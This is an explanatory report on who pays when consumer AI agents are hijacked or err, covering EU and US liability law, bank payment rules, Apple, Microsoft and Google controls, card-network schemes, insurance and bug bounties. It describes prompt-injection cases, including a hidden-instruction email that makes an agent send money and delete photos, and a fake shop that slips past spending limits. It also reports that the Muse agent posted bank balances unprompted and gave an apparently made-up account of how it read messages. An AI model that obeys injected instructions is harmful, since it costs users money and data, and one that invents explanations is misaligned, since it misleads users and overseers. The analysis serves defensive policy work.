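Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free software also counts if a company supplies it commercially.

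Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. A security flaw can make it defective. If an attacker exploits such a flaw to hijack an agent, the agent's maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker.

Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a help page admitting that an agent makes mistakes would not protect its maker. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including what people do when they aren't concentrating. The directive gives the example of someone operating machinery, but the description also fits a person who clicks "always allow" on the fiftieth request. A court can still reduce the compensation if the victim was negligent, for instance by not installing an update.

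A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for prompt injection, which has been public knowledge since 2022. The lack of a known fix does not help the manufacturer, because the defence depends only on whether the flaw could have been discovered.

A better argument for makers is that the public cannot be entitled to a level of safety no company can provide. But a victim could reply that an agent doesn't need a perfect model to be reasonably safe. Companies have known for decades how to make deletion reversible, so an agent that can permanently erase a photo library might be defective for that reason alone. Courts have not yet ruled on either argument.

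Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which has defeated many claims over software. The directive makes this easier. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use its licence terms to exclude or cap its liability.

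The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. They exclude data that the victim also uses for work, and the victim can usually claim nothing if a free backup exists. Small claims become easier because the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Under the directive, agent makers are not liable for purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns companies selling agents that they will be liable for destroyed private data but not for lost money. The owner of the stolen tax documents in the earlier inbox example would have no claim either. The directive therefore excludes leaks, which nobody can reverse, even though it covers deleted files that an undo button can often restore.

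Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so OpenClaw is probably exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product would be liable for OpenClaw's defects as well as its own. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home and connects it to a paid model could try suing the model's maker, but the maker would probably argue that the fault lay in OpenClaw.

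### Late laws and older agents

EU countries have to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. In Germany, the new rules will cover apps and AI from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, Januschewsky reported.

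Someone in a country that has missed the deadline for writing an EU directive into national law generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company. The courts there must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and a victim might be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but both options are weaker than having the law in force.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An older agent comes under them once its maker substantially modifies it, which can happen through a software update. Makers often replace the model inside an agent, so the rules may soon cover many older agents. But a change counts as substantial only if it alters the risk. Unless product safety rules set another test, the change must also go beyond what the maker foresaw in its original risk assessment. A maker that planned for new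 models from the start could argue that no single replacement is substantial.

Muse had launched only in North America by late October, so European law will affect it only if Meta offers it in the EU.

### Other European laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, covers software that people install and any remote processing that the maker provides and the software needs. An agent in a phone app or a browser such as Comet should therefore fall under it. An agent used only through a website probably does not, because the act leaves most pure cloud services to other EU laws. If an agent is offered both ways, the act could cover only the installed version, even though both versions use the same model and have the same weaknesses.

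The act bans the sale of products with known exploitable flaws. Read literally, this could keep every agent off the market, because prompt injection works against all of them to some extent. Regulators will more likely accept reasonable protections, since the act ties its requirements to each product's risks. The standard they set will also affect lawsuits, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question.

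The AI Act adds little for someone who has lost money or files, because it gives victims no right to compensation. It requires makers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and makers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks. Its strictest duties concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which most personal agents don't perform. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers have delayed a core part of the act. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents.

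In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove claims under national law, including some for financial loss. When Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Any new law would also have to divide responsibility among the companies that supply the model, the agent and its tools, a problem Jahangir discussed with the Socialist member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

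The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data against leaks with appropriate security, and it lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that fear of misuse after a cyberattack can count as damage. It also ruled that the company has to prove its security was appropriate, but that a successful attack is not enough to prove the security was poor. The maker of an agent could therefore defend itself by showing that it had used the best protections available.

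### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on consumer agents concerns access to websites rather than losses. Amazon sued Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on how hacking law applies to agents.

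That law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains why the court thought Perplexity had probably not done so. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The court considered the agent a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

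Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon returned to the lower court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It had just blocked Muse from its shop on similar grounds, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case against Perplexity has not reached a final judgment.

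The ruling may not protect every agent. Muse works from a virtual machine on Meta's servers, so Meta's computers do contact the websites it visits. A court might decide that Meta accesses those sites itself.

### Who made the payment?

Calling an agent a tool helps people who want to use one on Amazon, but it could hurt them in a dispute with their bank. Regulation E, the American rule for debit cards and bank transfers, protects customers against unauthorised payments, meaning those that someone else starts without the customer's authority and that don't benefit the customer.

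The rule generally does not protect customers who gave that person their card or login details. The official commentary says this holds even if the person goes beyond what the customer allowed, unless the customer has told the bank that the person may no longer make payments. It gives family members and co-workers as examples. If an attacker's message makes an agent send money, the result depends on who made the payment in the eyes of the law:

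| Who made the payment | Why | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The agent is only a tool | The customer |
| The agent's maker | The customer gave it access, and it went too far | The customer |
| The thief | The thief took over the agent and had no authority | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly |

The last answer seems the fairest, because the thief chose the amount and the recipient, much as someone with a stolen password would. But JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, ActuIA reported. Neither that warning nor the Ninth Circuit's decision settles the matter. Banks cannot take away customers' rights under Regulation E by contract, and the decision concerned a different law, though a bank's lawyers would surely cite it.

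If an agent pays the wrong person by mistake, there is no thief who could count as the payer, so the customer would probably lose the money unless the recipient returned it or the agent's maker reimbursed the customer.

Credit cards have a similar problem, because the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability applies only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In 1978 an Alabama court refused to apply the limit for a cardholder who had let a business associate spend up to $500, although the associate spent more than $5,000. A court could treat an agent with a saved card much the same way. But credit card customers can dispute charges for goods that never arrive, which would help if the thief had posed as a shop.

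### What makers owe American users

OpenAI's and Meta's general terms have long capped most claims at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. A user of a free agent could therefore recover at most $100 if a court enforces the cap. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability entirely. As the Mortenson case showed, American courts often uphold such terms, even when the maker knew about the fault.

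Some courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's death. Claims for stolen money would be harder to win because the law usually limits suits over purely financial losses.

The FTC can act against a maker that misleads users about security, or whose practices cause substantial harm that users cannot reasonably avoid. Constantin noted Meta's claim that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", which is specific enough for the FTC to test. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers.

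Few American laws deal directly with harm from agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't give victims a new right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products, but it has not become law.

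### Promises and official advice

In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. These commitments are voluntary and give users no right to compensation, though the FTC might treat breaking a public promise as deception.

In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, asked for advice on securing agents, and the next month it began a programme on agent standards. Companies do not have to follow its guidance, but courts may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, so it could eventually influence who pays damages.

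China restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies and state-run companies in March 2026, while local governments such as Shenzhen's were offering support to businesses that build on it. The restrictions mainly protected the state's own systems and left private users free to install OpenClaw.

Britain has mostly issued guidance, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's non-binding advice to plan for successful attacks. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, stressed in January 2026 that organisations using agents remain responsible for complying with that law. The EU's new liability directive does not apply in Great Britain, where it is still unclear whether software by itself counts as a product.

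### One message, two losses

Suppose someone buys an agent in January 2027 and connects it to a bank account and a photo library. An email with hidden instructions makes the agent send £900, or the local equivalent, to a thief and permanently delete ten years of family photographs that were not backed up. The thief owes the victim for both losses but has disappeared.

| Loss | EU country with the new rules in force | United States |
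|---|---|---|
| The money | The bank, if the payment was unauthorised and the customer was not grossly negligent | The bank, if a court treats the thief as the payer |
| The photographs | Probably the maker, but perhaps for very little | Mostly the customer |

In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, and the customer loses at most €50. But European banks usually ask customers to confirm online payments, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. A customer who confirmed this payment without checking the recipient probably authorised it and would lose the money. If the agent had the login details and passed the checks itself, the bank could argue that the customer was grossly negligent in handing over those details, which would remove the €50 limit.

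The customer could then try to recover the money from the agent's maker. The new directive would not help, because it excludes purely financial losses. The customer would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which differs between countries.

The claim for the photographs is much stronger. The customer could argue that an agent is defective if it obeys a stranger's email and cannot undo the result. But the directive guarantees compensation only for material losses, such as the cost of trying to recover the files. Each country decides whether to compensate people for the sentimental value of photographs, so a maker that loses the case could still owe almost nothing.

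In the United States, the customer would probably recover little for the photographs. The maker's terms may cap the claim at $100 for a free agent, courts disagree about when digital files count as property, and family photographs have almost no market value. The customer's best hope of recovering the money is a refund from the bank.

In Britain, the bank would have to refund the £900 if the payment was unauthorised. If it was authorised, the refund rule for scams might apply, but that rule protects customers who have been deceived by a criminal. Here the criminal deceived the agent, and the customer may never have seen the email. A bank could argue that the customer authorised the payment by giving the agent access, and that the payment was not a scam because nobody deceived the customer. If that argument succeeded, the customer would be worse off than someone who had read the email and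 fallen for it. The regulator could prevent this by stating that deceiving a person's agent counts as deceiving the person.

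## What are platforms, payment networks, insurers and large buyers doing now?

Apple is testing Mac controls that let people give an agent access to a few folders and apps instead of nearly everything. The card networks have built ways to recognise agents and limit what they spend. Insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk, and some employers have banned agents from work computers. None of them seems to have published evidence that users now lose less.

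### Apple and the Mac

An iPhone user can agree to everything an agent asks for and it still can't read their email or iMessages, but a Mac user who does the same gives it access to almost the whole disk. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, estimates that there are around 150 million Mac users and thinks most of them don't know about this difference. They click OK because they assume the Mac protects them as their phone does.

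Apple announced new controls on 2 October 2026, days after Jason Aten and Meta disagreed over whether Muse could read his Mac messages without Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Mac developer Manton Reece tested part of Meta's account and described the results in Reece (2026), *Muse privacy and trust*. He added code to his own app to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. When he tried to go through another program that had Full Disk Access, macOS showed a request that Aten would have noticed.

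Reece also thinks Muse's first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications, was made up. His tests support Meta's account of Full Disk Access, but they don't settle whether Aten enabled the Messages connector. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports Aten's claim that he explicitly declined to connect Messages and later found it enabled in Muse's settings. Clearer prompts might have helped if Aten turned on Full Disk Access without realising it, but if he didn't turn it on, the cause may be a fault that new prompts won't fix.

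Without naming Muse, Apple said in its notice that some developers were using Full Disk Access, a permission meant for backup programs, in ways that exposed users' mail, messages and browsing history. Apple added that this could also harm the people those users write to, a risk that makers of agents rarely mention.

The controls appeared on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. When someone adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders" (Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). To give the app full access, they have to choose "Bypass System Protections", click OK for each type of data and enter a password. Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others, so a user can now give an agent access to Mail but not Messages, according to Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. A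 test version from early December shows users, before they agree, how many emails or messages an app could read (Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*).

This is closer to Microsoft's 2022 macro block than to the old Word warning, because the easy choice is the safer one. But someone who has just installed an agent wants it to work, so they have a reason to click through every step. macOS doesn't let apps specify which folders they need, so the company that wants the access has to advise users on how much to grant.

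Tsai, who develops Mac software, also wants a read-only option. Without one, someone who lets an agent search a folder may also be letting it delete the folder's contents. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that the changes apply only to new requests. Anyone who gave an agent Full Disk Access before the update will still be sharing everything. Some testers are already annoyed by a menu-bar reminder that they can't dismiss.

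Apple's controls cover data on the Mac, but not a mail account that a user has connected directly to Muse's virtual machine on Meta's servers. They also can't limit what an agent remembers or infers. The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) describes a Google Research report that uses the word "ghost" for knowledge an agent keeps after the user deletes the source, such as a summary of a deleted email about their salary. The report also gives a hypothetical example of an agent that tells a restaurant about its owner's diet and a pharmacy about their medication times. Each message is reasonable, but someone who saw both could guess the illness.

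### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft limits what AI agents can do in Windows. Its Copilot Actions agent is off until the user changes a setting, according to *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Agents work in a contained area under their own Windows account, so Windows can give them fewer permissions than the user has.

But Windows Latest (2025) found that switching the setting on let agents read and change files in several personal folders, including Downloads and Desktop. SecurityWeek reported Microsoft's warning that only people who understood the security implications should enable it. Keeping the feature off by default protects people who don't want it, but does little for those who turn it on. The separate account also can't contain an agent that someone installs normally and runs under their own account.

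Google described protections for Chrome's agent in December 2025. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It doesn't see the web page, so text hidden on the page can't influence it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task and asks the user before a purchase. These measures apply to Google's agent in Chrome, so they don't protect people who use Muse.

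### Are platform owners protecting users or themselves?

Apple is reportedly building an agent and has considered releasing it as early as the end of 2027. In *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent*, Feeley (2026) expects Apple to restrict rival agents and charge them for access. He recalls Steve Jobs saying in 2008 that Apple did not intend to make money from the App Store, which opened with Apple taking a 30% cut.

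So far the Mac controls don't fit that prediction very well. Apple charges nothing for the permissions, and a determined user can still grant full access. Gruber had worried that Apple would go too far, but decided in November that the changes gave people more control over their Macs. But Apple chooses which backup and accessibility apps can skip the new steps, and it could use that power unfairly. A good test will be whether Apple's own agent has to show the same prompts as Muse.

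The conflict is sharper on the iPhone, where, according to Gruber, the EU wants to force Apple to let other companies' agents read a user's iMessages. People would have more useful agents to choose from but would lose a protection they can't turn off by accident.

### Paying through an agent

Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes for agents in April 2025. The schemes replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent, so a thief who copies the token can't easily use it elsewhere. The cardholder approves the agent and can limit how much it spends.

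Shops also need to distinguish a customer's agent from a hostile bot. In October 2025 Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an approved agent uses a secret key to sign its requests to a shop. The shop checks the signature against a matching public key. The signature works only for that shop and only briefly, so nobody can save it and reuse it later.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. Anyone impersonating the agent would fail the signature check. If hidden text on a web page makes the real agent try to buy a $900 watch, the spending limit should block the payment. But if the text sends the agent to a fake shop selling shoes for $110, the payment can pass both checks, because the price is under the limit and the signature shows only which agent is paying, not whose instructions it is following.

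The user may then have to dispute the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Mastercard and dozens of other companies backed in September 2025, creates evidence for such disputes. Users who are present at checkout sign the final basket, while others sign instructions in advance, such as the item and the highest price. A bank can later compare the purchase with what the user signed. That would help the customer dispute the watch. The shoes match the instructions, so the customer would need another reason to dispute them, such as non-delivery.

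These records help establish what happened, but neither network seems to have announced a rule requiring the maker of a hijacked agent to pay for the losses. Card rules mainly divide losses between banks and shops. The shift to chip cards worked because shops could buy new terminals and banks could issue new cards, but shops and banks can't make Muse harder to hijack.

The networks can put pressure on agent makers because they decide which agents can take part in their schemes. They could require security tests, or drop an agent that causes too many disputes. This would work only if makers needed the schemes. An agent can avoid them by typing a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page, and the shop may not know that an agent made the purchase.

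### Insurance

Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of adding standard wording to a business's general liability policy to exclude claims involving generative AI. Verisk, whose forms many insurers use, wrote several versions, and the broadest excludes both injuries and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

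These exclusions affect private users indirectly. If a small company's agent turned on an oven and started a fire, the customer might win in court and then find that the company had neither insurance nor the money to pay. Meta could pay such a claim itself, so the exclusions put the least pressure on the largest makers. The exclusions also matter less for stolen money and lost files, which businesses usually insure under separate cyber policies.

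Some insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for agents to a security standard, AIUC-1, and regular tests.

Insurance could in principle reward better security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance a year of causing a $5 million loss. An insurer would need to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover it. If better controls halved the chance, the premium could fall by $50,000 a year, and the agent's maker would have a reason to spend up to that much a year on those controls.

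But insurers normally estimate such chances from past claims, and agents have produced few. Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused as many as 10,000 losses at once. A flaw in a popular agent could cause that many losses, so insurers may stay cautious even if individual losses remain small.

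### What employers demand

In February 2026 *Wired* reported that several technology companies had banned OpenClaw. A Meta executive had told staff to keep it off their normal work laptops or risk losing their jobs. By then Meta was using early versions of Muse. The ban and Muse's isolated machines probably reflect the same concern, though there is no evidence that one led to the other.

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its analysts said the default settings put convenience ahead of security. Among other dangers, they thought employees might have an agent complete their compulsory security training.

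An employer's ban on an agent protects the employer's data, but employees can still connect the same agent to their personal mailboxes. Private users benefit only if makers improve the product to win business customers and then give everyone the improvement. Microsoft gave companies a strong block on Office macros in 2016 but didn't turn it on for ordinary users until 2022.

Organizations may again be getting protections before consumers do. Microsoft has offered company administrators policies to disable agent features in Windows, restrict their settings and review what agents did, but a family has no administrator to do this. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for business and education customers, which cuts off some of the routes by which ChatGPT could leak data. OpenAI said it planned to offer the mode to consumers later, but even then it would be optional rather than on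 by default.

### Bounties and standards

Meta's bug bounty for Muse, which was private before the launch, is unusually generous. It pays up to $300,000, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, according to Sheasha. In October 2025, Google announced a standard top award of $20,000 for attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions.

High awards give honest researchers a reason to spend weeks looking for flaws in a product, but criminals may earn more by exploiting those flaws. A thief who made $100 from each victim would earn $130,000 from 1,300 people, or about one in 2,300 of Muse's weekly users. Bounty rules also affect what researchers look for. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. This excludes flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten is still useful to someone who can send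 it to thousands of people.

Bounties help less with an agent's own mistakes. When Meta's employees reported that Muse had posted bank balances unprompted, Meta called such episodes isolated incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). An outside researcher can't easily reproduce a mistake like that to claim a reward, so the maker has to keep count itself and has little reason to publish the total.

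Shared standards are at an early stage. OWASP, the software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. That month Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and Block. At that point the protocol still did not require checks on who was allowed to use a connection.

An agent maker can ignore the OWASP list without losing a customer. The card industry can enforce its standard because shops that ignore it can lose the ability to take cards. Independent tests could help buyers compare products, but the best public ones, such as the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, mostly cover models rather than finished products, so they can't show how well Muse's Sentinel or a dot's Custom Rules would protect someone's inbox.
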